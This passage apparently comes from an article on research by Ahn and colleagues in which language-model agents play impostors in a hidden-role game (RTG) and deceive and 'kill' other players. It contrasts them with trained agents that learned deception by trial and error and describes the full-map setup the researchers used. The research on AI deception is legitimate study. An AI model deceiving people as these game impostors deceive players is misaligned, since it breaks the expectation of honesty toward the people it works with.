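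These models had advantages the RTG agents lacked. They had learned from human writing, which is full of lies and disguises, and their instructions stated the purpose of their role. Control red had to discover any use for deception by trial and error. The language models still struggled with the limited view that makes RTG difficult. When Ahn and colleagues restricted impostors to what they could see in front of them, the impostors killed nobody in ten games. For the main experiments, the researchers gave every player a full map showing the others' last known positions.
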